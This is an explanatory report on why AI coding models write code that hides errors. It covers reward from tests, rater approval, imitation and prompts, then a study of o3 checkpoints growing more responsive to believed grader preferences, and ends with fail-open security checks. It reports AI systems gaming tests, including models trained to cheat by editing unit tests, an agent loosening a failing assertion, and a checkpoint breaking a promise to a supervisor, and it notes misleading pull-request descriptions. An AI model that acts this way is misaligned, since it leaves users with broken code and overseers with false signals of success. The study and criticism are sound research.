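This result depends on the assumptions. If the call failed in only 2 percent of runs, silent code would gain 0.6 points, and tests in 0.7 percent of tasks would cancel that gain. If developers replaced every outside service with a stand-in that never failed, silent code would gain no advantage from outages. Tests that check exact values also help, because a test that expects 0.92 rejects 1.0.

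A broad exception handler also hides the model's own mistakes, and a model in training may make many of them. The rate of hidden errors could therefore be high even in a sandbox with no internet connection.

### Rewards from tests

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made the best-known complaint about this habit. Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", blamed reinforcement learning, and asked for better rewards when exceptions occur. Karpathy admitted at the start of the post to not knowing what the labs were doing, so this explanation is an experienced user's guess. Karpathy followed up with a joke about an agent dividing *a* by *b*, illustrated with a picture of absurdly cautious code. Goedecke also suspects that training encourages fallbacks.

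In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy criticized reinforcement learning to the podcast host Patel for making every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the mistaken ones. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because one final score has to guide a long series of actions. If a successful program contains a pointless `try` block, training reinforces that block along with everything else.

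This alone would not make pointless `try` blocks more common, because they also appear in failed attempts, where training makes them less likely. If they don't change whether the code passes, the two effects roughly cancel, and the habit may drift up or down by chance. Karpathy's description helps explain why training does not remove these blocks, but to spread steadily they need an advantage such as the six points in the example.

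If rewarding models for passing tests is the main cause, silent fallbacks should become more common during reinforcement learning on code. They should increase most in tasks where operations often fail and the tests are loose, and decrease when developers add tests that require the code to raise errors.

Some rewards already discourage swallowed exceptions. Real projects often have tests that check whether bad input raises an exception. Under Surge AI's reward, a model that broke such a test while fixing something else would score zero. Whether the overall incentive favors raising errors or hiding them depends on the mix of tasks, which varies by developer.

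### Approval from people

Parris and Twiss both suspect that models learn to produce code that appears to work. Twiss thinks this happens because developers train the models on whether users accept the code.

Human ratings could teach models to hide errors without any bad intent. Suppose a rater compares two versions of the shop's sales page while the payment service is down. One shows an error message and the other shows a neat table of sample figures. A rater with a few minutes for each comparison will probably choose the table. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score sample figures higher than error messages.

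Users may also accept code before its hidden errors appear. A user may run a program once, see a plausible result and click "Accept". If the program gives a wrong answer during an outage three weeks later, the recorded acceptance does not change.

People may also accept a plausible default more often than a test does. If they accepted it 80 percent of the time instead of 30, the silent code in the earlier example would succeed in 88 percent of cases (0.72 + 0.2 × 0.8), and its advantage would grow from 6 points to 16. Few raters would disconnect the service on purpose to see whether the program reports the failure, so human ratings would rarely include the equivalent of a test that requires an error.

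But experienced programmers often dislike this code. Goedecke describes deleting unwanted fallbacks before submitting changes, and a user who replied to Karpathy has to tell models that errors are "appropriate and good". If such users reject code with needless fallbacks, their choices would train a model to write fewer. The effect of approval therefore depends on who gives it and how closely they read the code.

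If this explanation is right, code that hides errors should be most common where users would otherwise see the failure, such as on a web page, and less common in code that only other programs use. Researchers could show raters pairs of programs that differ only in the exception handler, with the service the programs call switched off, and compare the choices of programmers and non-programmers. A developer could also check which version in each pair its reward model scores higher.

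Newer models did worse in Twiss's test. That result fits this explanation, but rewards from tests could explain it equally well, because newer models usually differ from older ones in both kinds of training.

### Imitation of existing code

A model that had learned only to continue existing code would also write some bad error handlers, because people write many of them. Tutorials may add to the problem, because they often simplify error handling to keep examples short.

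Some of Karpathy's own evidence points to imitation. He told Patel that when he used coding models on nanochat, a small program that covers every step of building a chatbot like ChatGPT, they kept misunderstanding the code because they had "too much memory" of how people usually do things on the internet. For instance, he had written a custom routine to synchronize eight processors during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard tool.

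Karpathy called the models "way too over-defensive" in the same part of the interview. They added `try` blocks as if nanochat were a large production system, although he had deliberately built it on simple assumptions. On this view, the models were copying habits that may be sensible in other programs. Karpathy therefore offered evidence for two compatible explanations within a few weeks.

Research on training data gives some general support to the idea that models hide errors because they imitate the code they were trained on. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on flaws in training data and in generated code. Some of the studies filtered or rewrote the data and found that the quality of the generated code changed. But few studies changed one property of the data and kept everything else the same. Model developers also often keep their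 training data secret, so researchers can't reliably trace a piece of generated code to its source.

The review illustrates how a flaw can carry over with an obsolete Python library that appears in a training example and again in code generated for a different task. An obsolete library is fairly distinctive, but a broad catch is much harder to trace because it appears in so much code and a model could also have learned it from a reward.

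Attempts to clean the training data could make the problem worse. In another example from the review by He and colleagues, a web page that registers new users saves each user to a database without any exception handling, then returns "Success". He and colleagues label the missing handling a robustness defect. But if the database raises an exception, the function stops before it returns "Success". A handler that closed the database connection and re-raised the exception would improve the code, whereas a broad catch that let the function continue would make it return "Success" after a failed save. A developer who kept only training examples with exception handlers might select for that mistake.

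If imitation is the main cause, a model should hide errors straight after pretraining, about as often as the code in its training data does. The rate should also vary by programming language, since human programmers wrote far more broad catches in C# than in Java. Imitation alone does not easily explain why AIRA found more swallowed exceptions in AI files than in human ones. However, a model's training data may contain a larger share of tutorials and abandoned projects than the human files in that comparison, which could explain the difference.

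### Prompts that demand a working result

The user's request can also encourage code that hides errors. "Make the sales page work" describes only what should happen when nothing goes wrong. A model can take a request for "robust" or "production-ready" code to mean that the program should never stop, and "fix this error" to mean that the error message is the whole problem. An instruction to leave out commentary, like the one in Twiss's test, discourages warnings.

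Several people raised this possibility in reply to Karpathy. One wanted to see the prompt behind the absurd division code, and another suggested asking for the same function again in the "best and most idiomatic" style.

Prompt wording alone can have a large effect. The same ChatGPT model misused `try` more often when Ren and colleagues added the general reminder to its prompt.

Højmark and colleagues found that prompts could change coding style in more recent models too. They told two versions of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, that their grader preferred one style and users preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences. When this information was in the user's message, the swap changed the share of programs in a given style by 56 percentage points in one version and 69 in the other. These are averages over three style choices, including whether to use `try` blocks.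 The models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about each one explicitly, so a passing remark may have much less effect.

If prompts are the main cause, the same model should write far fewer silent fallbacks when the request is neutral or says that errors are acceptable. Prompts are unlikely to be the whole cause, because training determines how a model interprets "make it work". Some vendors also tell their agents not to add fallbacks, which suggests models add them even when users don't ask.

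### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations could be partly right, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes. A model might learn broad exception handlers from existing code, write them more often after reinforcement learning, and use them most when a user demands a working result. Reinforcement learning can only reward code that hides errors if the model already writes it in at least some attempts.

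Comparing released models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, cannot show why models write code that hides errors, because the released models differ in size, data, rewards and standing instructions. Better comparisons change one thing at a time, and many of them need checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training.

| Main cause | Expected result | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
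| Rewards from tests | Silent fallbacks increase during reinforcement learning on code | Checkpoints before and after; training with and without tests that require errors |
| Approval from people | Raters and reward models prefer silent code when a failure would be visible | The same program with and without the handler, while a service is down |
| Imitation | The habit is present after pretraining, at about the rate in the data | Models trained on the same code before and after filtering |
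| Prompts | One model's rate changes sharply with the wording | The same tasks with neutral and demanding requests |

Tasks that test whether a model's code hides errors need an outside service that sometimes fails, because a program that hides the failure and one that reports it can behave identically until then. Researchers then have to check whether each program reports the failure, since counting `try` blocks would include those that handle errors properly. Pretrained models also need the tasks in a different format, such as the beginning of a function to complete.

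If the developer used test scores and human ratings in the same stage of reinforcement learning, a difference before and after that stage would still leave some doubt about which reward caused it. Researchers could separate the two effects by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with each reward. This is expensive for a large model, but they could do it with a small open one.

### Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of o3

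In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a study close to one of these comparisons. They wanted to find out whether o3 became more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They had access to four checkpoints from that run.

To change this belief, they trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and research papers, that described the preferences as facts. Stating a preference in the prompt did not work well, because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test and respond to that instead. The documents covered only what people or graders preferred and did not show any AI model acting on those preferences, so the model could not just copy the behavior.

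They chose three simple features of Python code:

- building lists with a compact expression or with a loop
- putting text in double or single quotation marks
- handling errors defensively or failing fast

For the last feature, defensive code catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback. Højmark and colleagues describe all three features as matters of style with no correct answer. That is reasonable for quotation marks and for many short exercises, but in a shop's software the choice between a fallback and an error can determine whether a customer pays the right price.

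Each experiment gave two sources conflicting preferences. For one copy of the model, the documents might describe a grader that preferred defensive code and users who preferred fail-fast code. For another copy, the documents reversed these preferences. Without this conflict, a model that switched to defensive code might have inferred that users wanted it too. Besides the grader and users, the sources included OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European Union laws about coding style.

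With six possible pairs, three features and two directions, the team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Each copy then wrote code for 14 sets of tasks. To compare the two directions, the team used log-odds:

gap = logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₂), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For defensive code, *p*₁ is the share of programs that use it when the documents say the grader prefers it, and *p*₂ is the share when they say the grader prefers the opposite. For example, hypothetical shares of 80 and 50 percent would give a log-odds gap of about 1.39. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's stated preference. Log-odds make it easier to compare common and rare features.

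From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the gap grew for all three pairs that included the grader. Averaged over the 14 sets of tasks, the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 for each. The pairs without the grader changed much less, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The evidence for an increase was weaker on the tasks closest to everyday agent work, a set of 133 programming exercises that the model solved with tools. The estimated probability of an increase on these exercises was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the grader pair, compared with at least 0.99 for every pair on a set of short Python tasks.

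A related experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. The latest checkpoint broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. With those preferences swapped, it broke its promise in 9 percent. For the earliest checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. A coding agent faces a similar choice when a service is unavailable and it can either report the problem or hide it.

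### The result for defensive coding

The study does not report a separate trend for defensive coding across the o3 checkpoints. The increase is an average over all three features, so quotation marks or lists could account for more of it than defensive coding does.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these versions and the original models the same kinds of invented documents. On the short Python tasks, both cheating versions responded more strongly than the originals to the grader's supposed preference about defensive coding. The effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

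Training that led a model to cheat on tests also made it more willing to write defensive code when it believed the grader favored it. This result does not show that the model wrote more fallbacks on its own.

In another set of tasks, both versions of Kimi K2.5 wrote `try` blocks very rarely, if ever, regardless of what was in the documents. Only about 1 percent of the models' reasoning mentioned the preferences described in the documents, so the models may not have connected what they had learned with the task.

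The team also checked whether the three features gave similar results, and in several of the gpt-oss-120b models, a pair with a large gap on one feature usually had a large gap on the others. This makes it more plausible that defensive coding followed the average in o3 as well, but the check did not include o3, and each correlation used only three data points.

The most relevant evidence about o3's own habits is a control measurement taken before any training on invented documents. The four checkpoints wrote code for the short Python tasks in their default style. Their rates of using `try` blocks rather than fail-fast code were all similarly close to one end of the scale, though none was 0 or 100 percent. The results show no sign that o3 became much more defensive between the earliest and latest checkpoints.

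This is only weak evidence against rewards from tests as the cause. The tasks were short exercises, such as selecting the names in a list that begin with A, with no outside service that could fail. Hiding errors earns little reward in such tasks, so training on them is unlikely to teach a model to do it. The earliest checkpoint had also already been through some reinforcement learning, so any increase may have happened before that checkpoint.

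The study quotes convincing but invented documents about coding standards, which the team generated with a language model to change what o3 believed. One is a company style guide which claims that defensive code from AI tools had 72 percent fewer test failures and that developers overwhelmingly prefer it. The company, the figure and the survey findings are all made up, so these documents are not evidence of what developers want or what OpenAI's real graders reward.

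The study therefore shows that one model became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader during one training run. It does not show that any real grader rewarded defensive code. But if the model believed that its grader penalized crashes, later checkpoints would probably act on that belief more than earlier ones, even if the belief was false or users wanted to see the errors.

The main result is also open to some doubt. The latest checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences in its reasoning more often than the earliest did, which could by itself increase the gap. The increase remained when the team kept only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, but this left very few answers from the earliest checkpoint. Most of the added sets of tasks had too few answers to compare every pair.

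OpenAI could use the same four checkpoints to test more directly whether rewarding models for passing tests leads them to hide errors. It could leave out the invented documents, ask each checkpoint to write programs that depend on an unreliable service, and count how many of the programs hide a failure. Including the model from before reinforcement learning would show how much of the habit was already there after pretraining.

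## How hidden failures pass tests and review

Code with a silent fallback usually goes through several checks before customers use it. The agent runs the program, automated tools examine the code, tests run, and a person may review the change. After release, software monitors the live system. Most of these checks rely on visible errors, which a silent fallback prevents.

### From the agent's edit to release

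Suppose the agent that writes `get_rate` has never seen a response from the exchange-rate service. It assumes the rate is in a field called `rate`, but the service calls the field `value`, so every lookup fails. Because the agent wrote the version with the broad catch, `get_rate` returns 1.0 each time.

When the agent runs the program, the exception handler hides the missing key. The page loads and shows a price, so the agent sees no error to fix. Without the handler, Python would print a traceback with the missing key, and the agent could correct it.

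Many projects also use a type checker, which checks that functions receive and return the kinds of value they declare. If `get_rate` declares that it returns a decimal number, the type checker accepts a default of 1.0 but rejects `return None`, even though the 1.0 is harder to notice.

The agent then writes a unit test that replaces the service with a mock.

```python
def test_get_rate(monkeypatch):
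    reply = Mock()
    reply.json.return_value = {"rate": 0.92}
    monkeypatch.setattr(requests, "get", Mock(return_value=reply))
    assert get_rate("USD", "EUR") == 0.92
```

The mock uses the field name the agent assumed, so the function finds `rate` and returns 0.92, and the test passes. When the agent opens a pull request, the project's server reruns all the tests and shows a green check mark.

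A reviewer opening the pull request sees a five-second timeout, a check for error codes, an exception handler and a passing test. This looks like careful work, and a version without the handler might look unfinished.

After the release, a monitoring system runs a health check, which is a request sent every few seconds to confirm that the shop responds. The team may also give the new version to a small share of visitors first and compare its error rate with the old version's. Since `get_rate` never raises an exception, the pages load and the error rate stays flat. If it did, price pages would fail for the first visitors, and the team could undo the release within minutes. To detect the silent failure, monitoring would have to compare the shop's prices with an independent exchange rate.

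### How often tests reach error-handling code

A test can reveal a bad fallback only if it makes the fallback run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java. Of the 4,387 that changed code other than tests, 49.6 percent also changed a test file.

Agents do not seem to neglect tests more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 23 percent of agents' commits changed test files, compared with 13 percent of other commits. These figures are not comparable with percentages of pull requests, because a pull request can contain many commits.

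A pull request can change a test file without the tests running its new code. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the test suites for 1,877 merged pull requests and recorded which added lines ran. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the added lines in Java and 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the added lines.

The agents' own tests helped less than one would expect from how many there were. In Python pull requests that included test changes, these tests raised coverage of the added lines from 24.8 to 34.5 percent. Only 22.5 percent of these pull requests showed any gain. In most of the others, the agent had added tests that ran code other than the lines it had just written. In Java, coverage rose from 70.5 to 86.1 percent. Many of the Java pull requests without a gain already had full coverage. In the others without a gain, the agents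 deleted 82 tests and added 31.

The study also reports a miss rate for each kind of code, meaning the share of added lines of that kind that no test ran. The test of `get_rate` above runs the line `try:` but not `except Exception:`, so the second line would count as missed.

| Kind of line | Java: lines added | Java: miss rate | Python: lines added | Python: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
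| `if` | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |
| Function call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Raising an exception | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| `try` and `catch` | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |

The gap is widest in Java, where tests ran most ordinary code but missed 37 of the 43 error-handling lines. That sample is very small and comes from only ten projects. The Python figure is more reliable, but it partly reflects how little Python code the tests ran overall. Python tests also covered error handling less than average, but the gap was much smaller than in Java.

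The team sorted each line by the innermost construct that contains it, so the `return 1.0` in `get_rate` would probably count as a return statement. The figures for `try` and `catch` therefore do not directly measure how often tests run the lines that return fallback values. The study has no human-written code for comparison, and its coverage figures come only from merged pull requests.

A low miss rate would not rule out hidden failures either, because a line counts as covered if a test runs it, whether or not the test checks the result. An agent could write a test that disconnects the mocked service and expects the function to return 1.0. The handler would then have full coverage, and the test would fail if anyone later corrected the function to raise an exception.

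Tests of established projects also concentrate on the happy path. In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems, including the widely used web tools Flask and Requests. Of the 5,372 functions that the tests ran, 21.4 percent raised an exception at least once. Among those functions, the median one raised an exception in one call out of ten. Many functions have no reason to raise an exception, so these figures don't measure how many error cases the tests missed.

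Hora and Fraser also point out that a test receives no signal when a function catches its own exception. One function in Python's email library tries to encode text and returns `True` if that raises an exception. The library's tests called it 32,846 times, and the exception occurred in about 200 of those calls. The exception is a normal way for this function to get its answer, but a test suite could trigger a harmful swallowed exception just as often and still pass.

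### What a mock leaves out

The mock in the `get_rate` test always returns the expected field immediately. The real service can refuse the connection, take ten seconds, send an error code or return a web page instead of data. None of this happens in the test, so the failure path never runs. The mock also accepts any arguments, so the test would pass even if the agent had misspelled the `from` parameter or used the wrong web address.

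Agents add mocks somewhat more often than people do. Hora and Robbes examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of the agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26 percent of other commits. They counted any new name in a test file as a mock if the name included a term such as "mock", "stub" or "fake".

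Some of this difference could arise because projects that use agents heavily also need more mocks, so Hora and Robbes compared agents with other authors in the same projects. Where agents had made at least 50 commits, the median share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other authors, a small effect. Where agents had made 10 to 49 commits, the medians were 27 and 24 percent, a negligible effect. The study did not assess whether any of the mocks were inappropriate or hid a failure.

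Mocking is also standard practice because it makes tests fast and repeatable. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found developers had introduced 83 percent of tests with mocks because the real component was unreliable, unavailable or hard to set up. Project owners disagree about how much to mock. The developers of Home Assistant, a home automation system, instruct agents to mock outside services with realistic data. The developers of browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, forbid mocking anything in tests except the language model.

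A mock can also simulate failures better than a real service, because nobody can ask the exchange-rate company to go offline for a test. This test takes only a few lines:

```python
def test_service_down(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(requests, "get",
                        Mock(side_effect=requests.Timeout))
    with pytest.raises(requests.Timeout):
        get_rate("USD", "EUR")
```

The mock raises a timeout, and the test passes only if `get_rate` lets the exception propagate, so the version that returns 1.0 fails. This is a small-scale form of fault injection, which means deliberately triggering failures.

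Ning and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a payment function may contact a bank up to three times. The mock bank times out on the first request and approves the second. A correct function then stops, but a faulty one sends a third request. Both report success, so a test that checks only the result passes both. The mock exposes the fault by checking that it received exactly two requests.

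Mocks can test a failure well if the author foresees it. For example, an agent that thinks of a timeout can write a mock that times out. But if it assumes the wrong field name, it will probably repeat the mistake in the mock. A single call to the real service, or a saved copy of a real response, would reveal the error.

### Mocks that run but do not match

Ning and colleagues tested how well models write mocks when a good version already exists. They took 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects, some of which they had extended or written themselves. They removed the mocks, the mocks' preset responses and the checks on how the code called them, then asked six models and three coding agents to restore the missing parts. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, which the team also tested without an agent.

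Running the tests and correcting errors helped the agents produce passing tests. In Java, 44 percent of DeepSeek's test cases passed without an agent, compared with 71 to 89 percent with one. But these tests were not consistently closer to the originals. Ning and colleagues scored the preset responses from 0 to 100, deducting points for missing and incorrect ones. In Python, DeepSeek scored 64 without an agent, while the three agents averaged 49. In Java, the agents scored slightly higher than the average of the six models.

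Mocks' return values were the hardest part to restore. In one financial library, the original mock returned a series of numbers with some values missing, and an agent replaced it with a series of ones. The test passed because it checked only the length of the result, but it no longer showed how the code handled missing values.

Agents also weakened checks that failed. One test should have checked for exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first checked for one call, and when that failed, it changed the check to require at least one. The new check passed, but it would also pass if the code made five calls. Like a broad catch, the edit removed the error message without correcting the mistake.

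To measure the effect of such changes, the researchers introduced small faults into the code, such as a duplicated or missing call. The original tests caught all the faults. In Python, DeepSeek's tests caught 97.5 percent of them without an agent and 70 to 90 percent with one. In Java, they caught 69 percent without an agent and 60 to 71 percent with one. These figures include only tests that passed on the correct code, so the agents and the model alone were not always judged on the same tasks.

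The study probably makes agents look somewhat worse than they are in everyday work, because the team removed the real components' code from the workspace and gave the agents five minutes per task. A mock can also differ from the original and still be reasonable. All the agent results come from one model, so they may not apply to other models.

### Judging an exception handler by reading it

If no test runs a handler, the reviewer has to work out what it does by reading the code. The main path of `get_rate` is fairly easy to follow with a sample response. But to judge the handler, the reviewer needs to know which exceptions `requests.get` and everything it calls might raise, and which of those would result from a bug. They also need to know where the 1.0 is used and whether the shop's owner would accept it.

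Much of the information needed to find a hidden failure is not in the pull request. Reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds or removes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers may easily spot obvious mistakes in a diff, but finding hidden errors in other parts of a program requires tracing what the change affects. The diff for `get_rate` shows `return 1.0`, but the line that multiplies a price by that rate may be in another file. Unrelated changes in the same pull request also make it easier to miss a critical one, and a fallback may be only two lines among several hundred.

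A test of the handler would give the reviewer a concrete result to judge. Few people would approve a test that expects a dollar to buy exactly one yen when the service is down, but the same mistake is much less obvious in `return 1.0`, which doesn't mention a currency.

A handler can also contain bugs, such as `logger.waring` instead of `logger.warning`, that have no effect until the first outage. A type checker can often catch this typo, but it cannot check whether a default price is acceptable.

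### Whether reviewers notice

Most of the available evidence on whether reviewers catch hidden failures comes from records of what happened to agents' pull requests. Researchers could measure this more directly by adding swallowed exceptions to some pull requests and counting how many reviewers object.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents. Of these, 35.7 percent had a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2 percent were rejected for reasons unrelated to the code's quality, such as duplicating other work, and the rest had no visible explanation. A silent fallback can keep a test from failing, which leaves the reviewer's comment as the main way to catch the fallback.

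Incorrect code is seldom the reason reviewers reject agents' pull requests. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), it accounted for 3 percent of 600 rejected pull requests, and incomplete code accounted for 2 percent. Rejections over swallowed exceptions would probably fall into one of these groups. Reviewers may catch more swallowed exceptions than these figures suggest, because a reviewer who notices a bad handler can ask for a correction and then accept the change.

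Review comments asking for a swallowed exception to be fixed cannot be very common. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments of any kind on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents (22 percent). Some of the other changes may have needed no comment, and some reviewers may have fixed problems themselves.

The agent's description of its work may not help reviewers find a hidden failure. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7 percent of pull requests. Some descriptions listed changes that did not exist, and others misrepresented placeholder or incomplete work. But comparing the description with the code would not reveal the problem in `get_rate`, because "Adds a currency lookup with error handling" describes it accurately.

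Instructions may discourage AI reviewers from reporting silent fallbacks. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic code review, includes a prompt that tells the reviewing agent not to flag issues that only "might" be problems or that require judgment. This is sensible because false alarms waste people's time, but a fallback causes no harm until something fails, and deciding whether its default is acceptable takes judgment. An agent that followed the prompt strictly could ignore `return 1.0`, although the benchmark did not test this. In Parris's small comparison, a language model also passed most of the checks that the AIRA scanner failed.

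Parris argues that standard review is poorly suited to such code because human developers write it less often and in a different form. That may be true of plausible defaults such as 1.0. The argument is less convincing for empty handlers and broad catches, because reviewers had plenty of practice with these in human-written code long before coding agents.

Some people do notice, as Goedecke did with agents' fallbacks and the ArchiveBox project did with Claude Code's bare `except:`. An `except:` followed by `pass` is easy to recognize without knowing anything about the program, but a reviewer has to stop and think about what 1.0 means to recognize that it is the wrong exchange rate.

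## Security checks that let requests through when they fail

A silent fallback in a security check can let an outsider in. When an error prevents the check from producing a result, the program must still allow or refuse the action. Allowing it is called failing open, and refusing it is called failing closed.

### A permission check that times out

Suppose only some of the shop's employees are allowed to issue refunds. A separate identity service stores each employee's permissions, and the refund page queries it before issuing a refund.

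```python
def may_refund(user):
    try:
        reply = requests.get(IDENTITY_SERVICE,
                             params={"user": user.id, "action": "refund"},
                             timeout=2)
        reply.raise_for_status()
        return reply.json()["allowed"]
    except Exception:
        return True  # don't block staff if the service is down
```

If the service does not respond within two seconds, `requests.get` raises an exception and the function returns `True`. Until the service recovers, any customer with an account who finds the refund page can refund their own orders. According to the comment, this is meant to let employees keep working, but the function cannot tell employees from anyone else without the service's response.

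As in `get_rate`, the broad catch also hides coding mistakes. If the code reads `allowed` but the service calls the field `permitted`, everyone has permission from the first day. An employee who is allowed to issue refunds won't notice the fault, because their refund should go through. Only someone without permission would discover it by trying a refund, and they might not report it.

The fail-closed version has no handler.

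```python
def may_refund(user):
    reply = requests.get(IDENTITY_SERVICE,
                         params={"user": user.id, "action": "refund"},
                         timeout=2)
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()["allowed"] is True
```

A timeout now raises an exception in the refund page, which can show the employee a message that permissions cannot be checked at the moment. Without `is True`, a reply of "no" would count as permission, because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

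Returning `False` from the handler would also fail closed, but the employee would see a message that they lack permission and might spend the outage asking a manager for access they already have.

Letting the exception through only helps if the calling function stops. This one does not:

```python
def refund(user, order):
    try:
        if not may_refund(user):
            raise PermissionError("Refund not allowed")
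    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Permission check failed")
    pay_back(order)
```

When the identity service is down, the function logs a warning and makes the payment. It also catches its own `PermissionError`, so it makes the payment even when the service is working and has refused the request.

The effect of a swallowed exception therefore depends on how the check reports a refusal. If the handler in `may_refund` contained only `pass`, the function would return `None`, which Python treats as false, so the check would fail closed by luck. In a check that refuses by raising an exception, the same `pass` lets everyone through.

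### The price of failing closed

If the identity service works 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. With the fail-closed version, nobody can issue a refund during those minutes. This does little harm, since a refund can usually wait an hour. If customers also need the service to log in, the shop loses 43 minutes of sales. An attacker who overloads the service can no longer steal refunds, but can still stop the staff from working.

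As with exchange rates, the shop can limit the disruption by using saved answers for a limited time, say ten minutes, when the service is unreachable. Most employees could then work through a short outage. An employee the owner has just dismissed might keep access for ten minutes, but a customer who never had permission would not gain it.

Some checks should fail open. Many sites limit how often a visitor can search, to keep the load down. If the search counter breaks, blocking every search would do more harm than allowing a few extra. A limit on password attempts may use the same code, but it protects customers' accounts, so failing open there risks much more harm.

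### A malformed signature and a missing secret

When a customer pays, the card payment company sends the shop a message. Anyone on the internet could send a similar message, so the company adds a signature, a code it calculates from the message and a secret key that only it and the shop know. The shop repeats the calculation and compares the results.

```python
def is_genuine(message, signature):
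    expected = hmac.new(PAYMENT_KEY, message, "sha256").digest()
    try:
        return hmac.compare_digest(expected, bytes.fromhex(signature))
    except ValueError:
        return True  # unknown format, don't lose the payment
```

The signature should contain only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. If it contains any other letter, `bytes.fromhex` raises a `ValueError` and the function accepts the message. An attacker can order a laptop without paying and get it shipped by sending the shop a message that marks the order as paid, with "zz" as the signature.

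This handler names a specific exception, so a rule against broad catches would not flag it. Failing closed also does much less harm here than in the refund example. A signature that the shop cannot read is almost certainly not genuine, whereas a timeout is no evidence of whether an employee has permission. The handler should return `False` and alert someone, in case the company has changed its format.

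A default value can open a security hole without any exception handler:

```python
SESSION_SECRET = os.environ.get("SESSION_SECRET", "dev-secret")
```

The shop uses this secret to sign the token that a customer's browser presents after login. The default, "dev-secret", saves developers from configuring a secret on their laptops. If nobody sets one on the live server, the shop signs every customer's token with the default. Logins work normally, but anyone who has seen the code or guesses the secret can sign a token that names the shop's owner.

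`os.environ["SESSION_SECRET"]` raises an exception at startup if the secret is missing, before any customer can log in. A random secret generated at each start would also be safer than a fixed one, although every restart would log out all customers.

### How attackers cause the error

An attacker can try to make a security check fail, whereas ordinary fallbacks run when something breaks by accident. One bad character in the forged payment message is enough to make its check fail. For the refund page, an attacker could flood the identity service with login attempts until its replies take longer than two seconds.

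An attacker may be able to get past such a check just by repeating the request. If one call in 1,000 times out by chance, a script that requests the same refund 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one timeout (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and with 5,000 requests the chance is over 99 percent. That failure rate would be acceptable for product recommendations, but here it makes a persistent attacker almost certain to succeed.

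MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *CWE-636*, the entry on failing open, gives the example of a network switch, which uses a table of addresses to send traffic only to the machine that should receive it. If an attacker fills the table with false entries, some switches send all traffic to every connected machine, including the attacker's. MITRE suggests limiting the number of entries for each connection, so that an attack on one leaves the others working normally.

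Browsers stop a page's code from reading data on other sites, and to enforce this they may keep using the first network address they found for a site's name. In another of MITRE's examples, a browser stopped holding to that address after a failed connection, so an attacker could point the name at a different machine and get around the protection.

### How MITRE and OWASP classify the weakness

CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely", covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options, such as using the weakest encryption or the most permissive access rules. Until October 2026, the title also included "Failing Open", which MITRE now lists as an alternate term.

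MITRE says the weakness typically comes from wanting to "fail functional" to keep administration and support costs low. The entry dates from 2008, but the comment in `may_refund` describes the same goal.

MITRE's *CWE-390* covers programs that detect a specific error but do nothing to handle it. In one example, a Java function reads a file, and its exception handler contains only a comment saying the exception is caught so that the program will compile. If the file cannot be read, the function returns null. MITRE warns that an attacker could use an ignored error to put a system into an unexpected state. It recommends that the program fix the problem and try again, or alert the user and then either continue or shut down cleanly.

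The entry rates automated static analysis as highly effective at finding this weakness, though only for some instances. Failing open is probably harder to detect this way, because `return True` in a handler is dangerous only if `True` means "allowed".

The entries overlap. The first version of `may_refund` fits CWE-636 because it returns the less secure answer. The `refund` function arguably fits both, since it detects the error, only logs it, and then pays. The missing secret may more closely match "Non-exit on Failed Initialization", which MITRE lists as a more specific form of CWE-636.

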